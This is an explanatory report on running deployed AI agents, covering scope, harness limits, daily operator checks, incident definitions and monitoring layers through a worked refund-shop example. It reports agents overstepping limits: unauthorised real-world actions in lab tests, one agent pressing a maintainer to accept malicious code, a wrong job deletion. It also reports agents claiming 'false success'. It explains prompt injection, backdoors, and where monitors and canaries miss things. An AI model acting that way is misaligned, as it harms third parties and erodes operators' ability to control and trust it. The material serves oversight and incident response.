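# Operating deployed AI agents: daily duties, logs and incident records

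## Agents, operators and incidents

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by calling tools that act on other systems. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers, fill in forms and make payments. Since an agent does more than produce text, a person or team, called its operator, has to set its limits, review what it does, stop it when it goes wrong and account for what happened.

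Operators take much of their vocabulary from cybersecurity, where teams have long kept logs, handled alerts and investigated break-ins. This vocabulary fits agents imperfectly, because an agent with valid credentials and an ordinary assignment can do something nobody asked for without any intruder being involved. Many of the best-documented cases of 2026 come from AI laboratories, where agents under training or evaluation did things their operators had not intended. Those cases are good evidence of what agents can do, but much weaker evidence of how often deployed agents will do it.

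### How an agent runs

An online shop, invented here as an example, uses an agent to handle refund requests by email. The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, read the returns policy, issue a refund through the shop's payment company and send an email. The shop has written down that the agent may refund orders up to 30 days old, up to $200 each, and only to the card used for the purchase. Everything else goes to a member of staff. This written statement of permitted actions, tools, data and spending is the agent's scope.

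The agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot look up an order or pay anyone itself. The software around it, called the harness, runs its tool calls, supplies its context and enforces its limits. For example, if a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked last week, the model can request an order lookup, and the harness runs it.

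1. The harness assembles the context, which consists of the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the four tools and the customer's email.
2. The model produces some working text, called the reasoning trace, and then a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to use one tool. Here it asks for the order with the number in the email.
3. The harness checks the request against its rules, finds the tool on the permitted list and queries the order database.
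4. The database returns the item, price and delivery date, and the harness adds them to the context.
5. The model runs again on the longer context and proposes a $60 refund. The harness compares the amount with the $200 limit, sends the request to the payment company and adds the confirmation number to the context.
6. The model proposes an email to the customer, and the harness sends it. On the next pass the model makes no tool call, and the run ends.

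The trajectory is the full ordered sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. If the customer had asked for a $450 refund on a coffee machine, the harness would have refused it and returned an error message as the result. The agent would then have continued from that message, perhaps by handing the case over to staff.

One email led to three tool calls here, and real agents often make more. BeyondTrust, an identity security company, counted about 1.28 million commands that coding agents requested over four weeks in response to some 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten commands per prompt. These figures come from Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic-language summary of an article that BeyondTrust sponsored. Larger systems multiply the number of actions again. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising guidance from US and allied cybersecurity agencies,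 describes systems of several agents working together, each with its own model, inputs, tools, permissions, memory and outputs.

The harness enforces only the rules programmed into it. Suppose the shop's engineer wrote a check on the amount of a refund but forgot the age of the order. A refund on a five-month-old order then passes every check and still breaches the scope. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* makes the general point that an account can have permission to use a tool while the task does not authorise every use of it. Its example is a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order. A log of successful and failed permissions will not reveal such a breach, because every permission was valid.

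### Who is involved, and what each can see

In the refund case, the provider is the company that develops the model and sells access to it. The shop is the deployer because it puts the agent to use under its own authority. The operators are the shop's employees who can change, pause or stop the agent, for example two people in customer service and an engineer. The user is the customer who writes in. The agent's actions may also have consequences for affected third parties, people or organisations that neither run nor use it. One example is an independent seller who lists goods on the shop's site and bears the cost of each refund.

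Here, "operator" means a person who runs the agent, and the shop is the deployer. Some providers, including Anthropic, use "operator" for the business that builds a product on their model, which would make the shop the operator. A laboratory that tests its own model is the provider, the deployer and the operators' employer.

Security duties only loosely match these roles. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, expects developers to assess the general risks of their models and work on defences against attacks. It expects deployers to provide isolated running environments, narrow access rights, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. It also lists tooling and harness providers as a separate group, so the shop may well depend on another company for the software that enforces its refund limit.

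What each party can see depends mostly on who runs the harness. If the shop runs its own and rents only the model, the division looks roughly like this:

| | Prompts | Reasoning trace | Tool calls | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes, as they reach its servers; retention varies by contract | Yes | The model's requests, and any results that return to the context | Only as the context describes them |
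| Deployer and its operators | Yes | Full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the provider | Yes, with results and refusals | Yes, in the shop's own systems |
| User | Their own messages | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | The email and the refund |
| Affected third party | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Only what turns up in its own accounts or systems |

Many companies instead buy an agent that the vendor hosts, so the vendor holds the trajectory. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga writes that the vendor can see what the agent wrote and which calls it made, but only the customer's audit logs, from its login system, cloud services and data platforms, record what those calls did. Mitiga has an interest in the subject, but the point follows from how the loop works. The vendor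 can see from a confirmation number in the context that the payment company accepted a refund, but not whose balance fell.

Third parties have the least information about an incident. The same writer reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party. The writer counts more than 80 cases in total. Those affected included the model-hosting company Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, and none of the organisations listed was training or testing an agent at the time. They had only the traces in their own systems, without the agents' prompts or tool calls.

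### Anomalies, near misses and incidents

An anomaly is anything in an agent's activity that departs from what its operator expects, whatever the cause. If refunds triple on a Monday morning, that is an anomaly, even if a faulty batch of kettles caused it. An incident is an event in which the agent breaches a limit that matters or somebody suffers harm. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

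The middle category, near misses, takes the most judgement. Suppose the agent requests a refund on the five-month-old order, the harness lets it through, and the payment company rejects it because the card has expired. No money moves, but none of the shop's own controls stopped the refund, so this is a near miss. The single $450 request that the harness refused is a weaker candidate, since the shop's limit worked as intended. Forty such requests in an hour would be a stronger candidate.

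Organisations also disagree about whether an incident requires harm. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, separates AI incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. This distinction affects how a recent British case would be classified. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some of the providers' safeguards switched off. Eurasia Review reports that the institute found 19 unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and pressed the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The investigators found no resulting harm.

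That looks like a hazard in OECD terms, and the opinion article treats it as a near miss. It could count as an incident under a definition based on breached limits. The count of 10 in 122 comes from a test designed to expose maximum capability, so it doesn't measure how often products in service fail.

### The definitions of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published a definition of that second type. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten practices, from technical controls and monitoring through evidence and shutdown to restart and notification.

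"Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use it in new documents. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the term incorporates the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, and that the order does not change which technologies federal law covers. An "SI agent" therefore need not surpass human ability at anything. The refund agent fits the agencies' description of one, which is a system that acts autonomously towards a specified goal and typically consists of a generative model plus "scaffolding software" (the harness).

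The refund shop is less clearly among the intended readers. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they add that the practices "may also apply to deployers". CISA's own description, quoted by The Vanguard USA, is narrower and stresses pre-deployment agents "with reduced safeguards". CISA and the NSA had already written separate guidance for companies bringing agents into ordinary use, together with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. ASD's ACSC, the Australian partner, hosts that guidance.

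The October document is voluntary, and a lawyer writing in the National Law Review notes that it expressly does not offer legal or compliance advice. The lawyer still expects its practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and its definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. That forecast seems plausible, if only because people who draft contracts need to get their definitions from somewhere.

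The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only safeguards that the operator imposed to specify the intended task or to keep humans in oversight. The National Law Review describes a control near miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

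The definition of a control incident does not mention harm. The word "implicit" broadens it considerably. For example, the shop never wrote that its agent must not phone a customer's employer about a disputed kettle, but such a call would breach a limit everyone understood. The word "significant" narrows the definition, so a single $60 refund on an order 31 days old breaches the agent's scope but is hardly a control incident. It is up to the shop to decide, preferably in advance, where to draw the line between that and several thousand dollars in out-of-scope refunds.

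### What "uninstructed" leaves out

The agencies call an action uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The second condition excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. NIST attributes this weakness to the way developers build agents on language models, which receive trusted instructions and outside data in one combined input. The model can therefore treat a malicious sentence in an email, file or web page as an instruction. If a customer's email to the shop contains hidden text telling the agent to refund every order on the account, and the agent does so, the refunds count as instructed because an attacker directed them.

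The same reasoning excludes a deliberately backdoored model, which somebody has altered to misbehave on cue. The agencies are trying to isolate cases in which the agent departed from its assignment without an attacker causing it, because those cases need a different remedy. After an injection, the organization needs to deal with the attacker and the route the injected text took to reach the agent. A control incident may involve no attacker, and the fault may lie in the model's training, the wording of the task or a missing check in the harness.

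The wording suits a laboratory better than a shop because it names only two sources of instruction, the operator and an adversary, and an honest customer is neither. If such a customer asks for a refund on a five-month-old order and the agent pays, the refund is uninstructed on a literal reading, even though the customer asked for it. A deployer that adopts the definition should say how it treats requests from users.

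Control incidents also differ from cybersecurity incidents, which are defined by their target, a computer system or its information, whereas control incidents are defined by their source, an AI system. A thief who steals the shop's payment key causes only a cybersecurity incident. An agent that pays out large refunds beyond its scope, unprompted, causes only a control incident. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised movement of physical machinery. An agent that breaks into a seller's account unprompted causes both kinds of incident, because the seller has suffered an intrusion however the shop classifies it.

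NIST plans to keep a similar division in its general guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part's scope would differ from the October definition because it would include misuse, which a person usually causes.

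Critics doubt that operators can apply the distinction in time. The BeyondTrust article that Lebanon24 summarises argues that an agent's intent is often unknown during an incident. Investigators do have the agent's identity, permissions and record of actions, so the article recommends that they first ask whose credentials it used, not why it acted. An identity-security company would naturally favour that order, but it is right for the first hour. If the refund agent sends forty payments to one card at two in the morning, the operator should pause it before finding out whether hidden text or the model's own error was the cause, because waiting only costs money.

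The objection weakens the definition less when it is applied later. Whether an action was "uninstructed" depends on where any instruction came from, which the operator can partly check by searching the emails and web pages that entered the context for text telling the agent to do what it did. The search can fail because the operator may not have kept the material and has little means of detecting a backdoor in a model it only rents. Until someone has looked, the accurate entry is "unauthorised action, source of instruction unknown", with any theory about the agent's intent recorded separately from the observed facts.

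## What operators do in an ordinary week

Operators' work begins before the agent handles its first email, because they can call an action unauthorised only if somebody has written down what the agent may do. After that, they run checks every day, rerun tests whenever someone changes the agent, and do slower jobs, such as access reviews, that are easy to postpone.

Much of the official advice on this work is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from US agencies and their foreign partners that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to extend an agent's access and independence in stages.

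### Before the agent goes into service

When a team asks to use an agent, somebody decides whether to admit it and records the decision in an inventory. The entry gives the agent's purpose, model version, tools, credentials and owner. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically comparing the inventory with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not on it. Without that comparison, the inventory omits any agent that people forgot to register. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant in a 2025 workshop who complained of not knowing who was using which AI systems, including on personal devices. Operators can find some of the missing agents by tracing access keys and model bills back to their source.

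The owner is a named person who decides what the agent may do and answers for the results. In June the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) advised departments using agents to assign human accountability for outcomes and support it with records that others can audit. In practice, the listed owner may have changed jobs or may be a shared mailbox. AWS's *Operational practices for agentic AI systems*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes a subtler failure in which teams state what an agent can do but not what it is accountable for, so operators cannot judge whether it is working.

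The owner and the operators then write the scope. Two employees could apply the refund shop's version differently, because it does not specify whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery. It also allows a customer with ten orders to collect $2,000 in one afternoon. A tighter version might read:

- The agent settles routine refund requests by email. The head of customer service owns it.
- It may refund an order up to 30 days after delivery, to the original card, up to $200 per order and $400 per customer per week.
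- It must not write to anyone except the customer who made the request, or promise a date for the payment.
- It hands everything else to staff, including any case where the email and the order record disagree.
- The owner reviews this page every three months and whenever a tool changes.

Next to each line, the operator writes what enforces it, whether a check in the harness, a monitor or a person. The harness can compare an amount with $200, but a simple rule won't reliably catch a promise about dates, so somebody has to look for those when reading trajectories. Writing this down would have exposed the missing check on the age of orders. AWS warns that teams often write such documents once and never return to them, while the agent's behaviour changes.

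The scope also determines which credentials the agent gets. The shop's engineer decides what each tool needs, issues a key that allows refunds but not withdrawals, and records who issued it and when it expires. Lending the agent an employee's login is quicker, but the logs then can't distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts, whose permissions nobody reviewed after launch. An attacker who takes over one minor tool inherits all of that access, and the audit logs look legitimate because the payments come from a trusted account.

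Credentials can also end up in the wrong place. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes Zara, an agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Micro1 moved credentials out of its code repository only on 20 August 2026, when Zara was already conducting tens of thousands of interviews a week.

Finally, the operators test the agent on past cases and decide whether it is ready. They record the results with the versions of the model, prompt and tools they tested. The tests should include failures of the systems around the agent, such as a payment company that does not respond, because teams can easily test only cases where everything works. Even if the results are good, the agent should start with limited authority. For the first two weeks, the shop's staff might approve every refund, and then let the agent pay refunds under $50 without approval.

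### The daily checks

| Task | What comes in | What the operator decides | What record it leaves | How people neglect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert queue | Alerts from monitors | Close, investigate, or restrict or pause the agent | The reason for closing each alert, with name and time | They close alerts in bulk to empty the queue |
| Approval requests | Actions the scope reserves for a person | Approve, reject or ask for more evidence | The decision and the evidence the approver saw | They read only the agent's summary |
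| Trajectory sample | Some random runs and some risky ones | Whether the agent kept to its scope and got the right result | Run numbers and verdicts, including clean ones | They read only runs that an alert has already flagged |
| Refused actions and failed runs | Harness refusals, tool errors, unfinished runs | Whether the limit is right and whether the agent keeps pushing at it | The cause and any follow-up | They assume that a refusal needs no attention |
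| Costs and rate limits | Spending, length of runs, calls per minute | Whether the volume of work explains the figures | An explanation of anything unusual | They wait for the monthly bill |
| Complaints | Messages from users and third parties | Whether the agent caused the problem | A link from the complaint to the run | Customer service settles the matter and never tells the operators |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They suggest sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The shop can absorb a $60 refund, but it cannot unsend an email to the wrong person. The agencies also give priority to reviewing actions that guardrails or human reviewers have blocked. One blocked action shows that a limit worked once, but a run of them may mean that the task is impossible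 within the agent's scope or that the agent is trying variations of the blocked action.

Automated detectors can help operators choose what to read. The research survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers a study of "false success", where an agent reports finishing something it has not done. The study recommends using simple detectors to sort cases for people to review, not as monitors that act on their own.

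A random sample of runs is also worth reading, because a detector finds only what it was designed to find. If a fault affects 5% of runs, ten random runs have about a 40% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and fifty runs over a working week have about a 92% chance. For a fault in 1% of runs, the weekly figure drops to about 39%. Daily reading is therefore likely to find common faults within a week but often misses rare ones, so the operator adds the largest refunds and the longest runs by hand.

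Some field evidence suggests that reading an agent's output helps catch failures. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in his own personal-assistant agent system, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs. A person looking at the output eventually caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. These had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In one case, an error page from a web service ended up in the agent's context, and the model turned it into a confident report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" while every automated test passed.

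The 70% figure needs some care because Wu included only incidents in which the automated indicators had stayed green, which left out failures that the automated checks caught promptly. The study also covers only one system, whose owner classified the incidents with an AI assistant. It supports reading the output as an extra check, but it doesn't show how much automated testing operators could give up.

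An unexpected bill may be the first sign that an agent is stuck. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, an executive at JetStream, which sells software for governing agents, said that a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop, using up paid model time, than carrying out a large cyberattack.

### Changing a live agent

A new model version, an edited prompt, a different tool or a new harness rule can each change what the agent does. When someone requests a change or the provider announces one, the operators decide which tests to rerun, how many users get the change first and what result would make them reverse it. They record the old and new versions, the test results, who approved the change and when it took effect. People are most likely to skip this process for prompt edits, because these look like simple wording changes.

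According to *Reliability of AI Agents*, micro1 made three releases in 2026 that affected Zara's behaviour. The one on 12 April combined a new model alias, a rewritten component for choosing the voice and a large rewrite of the prompt. If interviews had gone worse on 13 April, the operators could not have told from the date alone which of these changes to reverse. An alias is a label for a model version, so a provider can also change the agent by pointing the label at a newer version, without the deployer doing anything.

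Rerunning every test after every edit can be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares cheaper methods using 574 past test runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The most accurate was adaptive testing, which chooses questions based on earlier answers. With 200 questions, or 38.5% of the full test, its estimate of the overall score was off by 1.03 percentage points on average. She and Lin still deployed fixed sets of questions, balanced by difficulty, because those were simpler to operate.

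An average score can hide a serious failure. An agent that answers 79 emails well and refunds the wrong card on the eightieth scores 98.75%. Operators should keep a short list of cases that the agent must always pass, and run each one several times because the model may answer differently each time.

After the tests, the operators release the change to a small share of users and compare results before extending it to more. They keep the previous version ready to restore, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. Some teams go further and keep an old model running beside the new one. Interviewees in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) said that prompts and tests become so closely fitted to one model that switching to a better one can break the agent. Restoring the old version does not reverse refunds that the new one has already paid,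 so operators also need a list of the runs that the faulty version handled.

### The slower jobs

Nobody has settled how often operators should do the remaining jobs. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question, and one participant asked them whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. For the refund shop, a monthly access review and a quarterly drill seem a reasonable start.

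In an access review, the operator gets a list of the agent's permissions and when it last used each, then keeps, narrows or removes each one. The record is the list with a decision and a name beside every line. People often renew every permission because nobody knows what would break without it. A permission unused for three months is a good candidate for removal if someone can restore it quickly.

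Operators need to test deliberately that logs arrive, because an empty alert queue looks the same whether the agent is behaving well or the monitor has stopped working. The operator triggers a harmless event, checks whether it arrives, notes how long it took and decides whether anything needs repair. Operators can easily skip this test for months. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months, and a monitoring script that had not worked for seven days. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up to his study, counts ten silent failures by the system's new monitoring component. On one occasion, the component also twice reported a fault in a mechanism that worked. The first draft listed only eight silent failures, and comparing it with the change history revealed the other two. The remedy was to give the monitor its own incident log.

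A drill starts from an invented event, such as forty refunds to one card at night. The participants decide who pauses the agent and who phones the payment company, and they record how long each step took and what went wrong. Organisations neglect drills partly because they assume they know how one would turn out. In a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, about 90% of IT leaders were confident of finding a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to gauge its effects within minutes. IT Brew, which reports the figures, does not give the sample size. The respondents were rating their own abilities, so even the 26% may be too high.

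Shift handovers need a written note of open alerts, pending approvals and recent changes. The incoming operator decides which items to take and signs for them. If the note reads "all quiet", the incoming operator can't tell what the outgoing operator checked.

Operators review a list of unfinished actions from past incidents. For each one, they decide whether the fix works, needs more time or should be abandoned with the owner's consent, and attach the evidence. The usual shortcut is to close an item when the engineer finishes the code, before anyone has tried to reproduce the fault. In Wu's system, faults recurred within days when the lesson led only to a single repair. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the system's formal checks had prevented none of them beforehand but blocked 87% from happening again, which is a good argument for turning each incident into a permanent test.

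### A Monday with the refund agent

Ruth, one of the shop's two customer service operators, starts at eight. Friday's handover note lists one open action: the engineer is adding the missing check on order age after the near miss with the five-month-old order. Ruth sends a test email from a dummy account and confirms that the agent's run appears in the log.

The only alert is about refunds. The agent has paid 66 since Friday evening, compared with about 22 on a normal weekend, and 48 of them are for the same kettle. Ruth opens six of these and finds genuine orders and photographs of cracked lids. She asks the purchasing manager to stop selling the kettle and closes the alert as "faulty product, six orders checked". She doesn't raise the alert's threshold, because nobody would remember to lower it afterwards.

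Nine approval requests are waiting. Eight are for refunds above $200, and the ninth is to send a refund to a new card because the customer's old account has closed. Ruth reads each customer's email and order record before the agent's summary. She approves seven of the large refunds and asks the eighth customer for a photograph. She rejects the ninth request and phones that customer herself.

The agent handled 240 emails over the weekend. Ruth reads ten trajectories chosen at random and the five behind the largest refunds it paid without approval. Fourteen of the fifteen are fine, but in one the agent promised a customer the money "by tomorrow", which it isn't allowed to do under its scope. Nobody has lost anything, so she records the run number and asks the engineer to look at the prompt.

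The harness blocked eight requests over the weekend, and all eight match cases in Ruth's approval queue. Two runs hit an error when the payment company did not respond in time. In one, the agent passed the case to staff. In the other, it tried again, received a confirmation and told the customer that a $60 refund was on its way, so Ruth marks the error as resolved. The model bill is twice the usual amount, although emails are up by only half. Most of the difference comes from one run, in which the agent looked up the same mistyped order number 90 times before the harness cut it off. She asks for a lower limit on repeated lookups.

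Just after noon, an independent seller complains that the shop has charged her twice for one kettle. Ruth finds the order and recognises the run she marked as resolved that morning. The payment company's records show two $60 refunds, eleven seconds apart. The first request had succeeded, but its reply was lost. The harness didn't flag the refunds because both were under the limit, and Ruth missed the second one because the trajectory contains only one confirmation.

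A third party has lost money, so Ruth opens an incident record, though this is hardly a control incident by the October definition. She credits the seller and searches the payment records for other orders refunded twice, but finds none. She decides not to pause the agent, because the fault occurs only when a missing reply is followed by a second attempt, and asks the engineer to block second attempts immediately.

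At two the engineer tests that block and the new age check together on 80 saved emails. One fails because the order came in two parcels and the check used the earlier delivery date. He corrects the check and reruns all 80. He then releases the change for every email immediately, because a gradual release would leave most refunds without the check, and a wrong refusal would probably at worst make a customer wait for a member of staff. He keeps the previous version and watches the refusals for an hour.

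Ruth hands over at four. Her note covers the kettle, the customer who still has to send a photograph, the incident number, the two changes and how to reverse them, and the two requests still with the engineer.

### How organisations actually do it

Few organisations have published anything as detailed as Ruth's Monday. The broadest evidence here comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about independence, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, including 47% who said fewer than five. Only 31 answered a question about how they evaluate agents. Of those, 74% (about 23 respondents) said they use human checks, and 52% said they use a second model as a judge.

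Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no formal benchmark and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between versions. Every team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. In two of these teams, the judge sent low-confidence answers to experts, who also received a random sample of the high-confidence ones, much like Ruth's mixture of risky and random runs. Many teams limited the harm their agents could do by giving them read-only access or releasing them only to employees at first.

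Smaller studies suggest that people limit how much they check. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers who use coding agents heavily set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which covers products built on language models more generally, 17 participants collected user feedback and 13 described automated tests, which practitioners often considered "bordering on useless". Eleven were turning improvised checks into reusable ones, and most of those teams had not finished.

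User feedback is also biased. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Operators can tolerate this because they should hear from unhappy customers first. But customers who receive undeserved refunds have no reason to complain, so feedback is unlikely to reveal those errors.

These habits match the May guidance on short runs, human approval and gradual release, but conflict with it on data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would restrict agents to non-sensitive tasks, yet 69% of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues retrieved confidential data. Only 3% of practitioners ranked governance as their top development priority, against 38% for core technical performance. The survey preceded the guidance, so it cannot show whether practices have changed since. Its respondents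 came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events for people who build agents, so it probably missed firms that bought an agent and never looked at its logs. It asked mainly how teams build and evaluate agents, and contains little about access reviews, drills or handovers.

Rao and colleagues, writing for NIST, help to explain the distance between advice and practice. They drew on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers to divide monitoring into six kinds:

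- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service stays up
- human factors, or how people and the system interact
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and rules
- large-scale effects on people

Ruth's day covers the first three reasonably well and touches on security and compliance. It includes very little about large-scale effects, which a shop with three operators could not measure anyway.

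The May guidance tells operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal reasoning, and to use several independent monitoring systems. The people Rao and colleagues heard from were still asking who should monitor, what a normal baseline looks like and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" They also cited cost, privacy, scattered logs and a shortage of trained staff. The guidance is more useful as a list of controls than as a work plan because it doesn't specify hours, staffing or how often to do most of the tasks. An organisation that cannot do everything on the list should probably start by naming the person who may pause the agent, because every other check depends on someone being able to act on what it finds.

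### Small firms, large firms and laboratories

In a small firm the same few people do everything. In Wu, an extreme case, one person owned and operated the whole system, and an AI coding assistant helped him repair it and write up the incidents. An operator like this knows the system well and can act without a meeting, but nobody checks his interpretation of events or covers for him at night. A firm this small is better off giving its agents few tools and low spending limits, since these restrictions apply even when everyone is asleep. It can also ask someone outside the project to read a few trajectories each month.

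A large firm would be more likely to divide the work. The product team owns the scope and the tests, an identity team issues credentials, security staff handle the alerts, and customer service receives the complaints. Each group may do its part properly and still miss something. Ruth's seller, for example, might have received a $60 credit from one department while the two refunds were recorded in another. Someone has to be responsible for the agent across all these teams, and complaints have to reach the people who can open the trajectory.

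Evidence on AI laboratories is thinner. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams at technology companies with research laboratories, but their main figures don't separate these teams from the others. Some differences can be inferred from the work itself. A laboratory that sells an agent has much the same duties as any large firm. But in training and evaluation, the agents are launched by researchers who want the run to finish, the model may be new, and some safeguards may be off on purpose. Approving each action is impractical across thousands of simultaneous runs, so the computing environment and the monitors have to enforce the limits. The authority to pause a run should belong to someone who does not need its results.

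## Why operating an agent is more than watching it

A dashboard could have shown Ruth almost every figure she worked with that Monday, including the 66 refunds, the eight refusals and the doubled model bill. Passive monitoring means collecting and displaying signals like these. Operators need the display, but they still have to work out which figures are wrong, who should act on them and how soon.

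Ruth also had a written scope to compare the agent's behaviour with, the judgement to tell a faulty kettle from a faulty agent, and the authority to pause the agent, although she decided against it. The double payment made the repair urgent, since the next lost reply might cost another seller $60. After the repair, the engineer checked that it worked.

Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He expects companies to keep adding dashboards that compare agents with an unwritten idea of good behaviour. He also warns that an agent can gradually gain tools and access until it does far more than anyone approved, even though nothing looked wrong on any single day.

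Even a good scope leaves room for judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user told the coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A dashboard would show an ordinary deletion request. To judge whether the request was wrong, someone has to find out whose job it was and what the user meant.

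### The time condition

An intervention prevents harm only if it takes effect first. Counting from the moment the unwanted activity begins:

detection time + judgement time + action time < time until the harm

Suppose a fault at two in the morning makes the refund agent start sending one $60 refund a minute to the wrong people. A monitor scans the payments every 15 minutes. The operator on call needs ten minutes to wake up and log in, five to read the trajectory and two to pause the agent. In the worst case, the payments continue for 32 minutes and cost the shop $1,920.

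If the shop can afford to lose only $480, the operator has eight minutes. A faster operator can't meet that limit, because the scan alone may take 15 minutes. The shop could scan every minute and have the harness pause the agent automatically after five refunds in five minutes, though this would cause some unnecessary pauses. It could also hold every refund for an hour before the money leaves. That would give the operator at least 60 minutes, and customers would barely notice the delay because card refunds often take days.

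Some actions cause harm before anyone can step in. An email to the wrong person does its damage when it arrives, so the shop has to check each email before it is sent or accept the risk. A monitor that raises an alert afterwards can only help with the clean-up.

MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. In other cases, nearly all the delay comes before anyone notices the failure. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. Judging alerts in half the time would not have helped, because no one had received an alert.

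Payments already in a queue may still go out after an operator presses the pause button, so operators should time the action until someone has confirmed that the payments have stopped. They often count it as finished when they press the button.

### Monitoring the model, harness, host and network

Two of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 deal with detection. Practice 3 covers monitoring for unexpected activity, and practice 4 covers testing and protecting the monitors. According to the National Law Review, the agencies want operators to define each agent's security boundary and scope of action, and to monitor four layers with both programmed checks and real-time monitors. In the refund shop the layers might work like this:

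| Layer | What the monitor examines | A sign of trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reasoning traces and outputs | Working text that treats the $200 limit as optional | Actions that the text does not mention |
| Harness | Tool calls, results and refusals | A third request for the same refund | Effects in systems outside the shop |
| Host | Files, programs and commands on the computer that runs the agent | The agent's program opens a file of staff passwords | The reason for opening it |
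| Network | Connections and the amount of data sent | A connection to an unfamiliar address | Misuse of a service the agent may contact |

A network control can both limit an agent and monitor it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company's own coding agents can connect to expected destinations, are blocked from some others, and need approval for unfamiliar ones. When an agent tries to reach an unfamiliar destination, someone can therefore review the request before any data leaves.

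The TechRadar writer objects that the four layers omit identity, meaning the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts on other systems. Those systems write their own logs, which the agent cannot alter. The objection is fair for deployers, since Ruth found the double refund in the payment company's records after the trajectory had misled her. However, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the opposite concern from the May workshop, that ordinary network, device and identity monitoring may not capture unauthorised agent actions. An operator therefore needs both the identity log and the trajectory.

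The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys, such as a fake customer record or an unused access key, that no legitimate task should touch. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes their purpose as detecting agents that have obtained access outside their intended bounds. The shop could put an invented order in a database the refund agent has no reason to open. Any attempt to read it deserves a look, so canaries produce few false alarms. But an untouched canary is weak evidence that all is well, because the agent may be misbehaving elsewhere.

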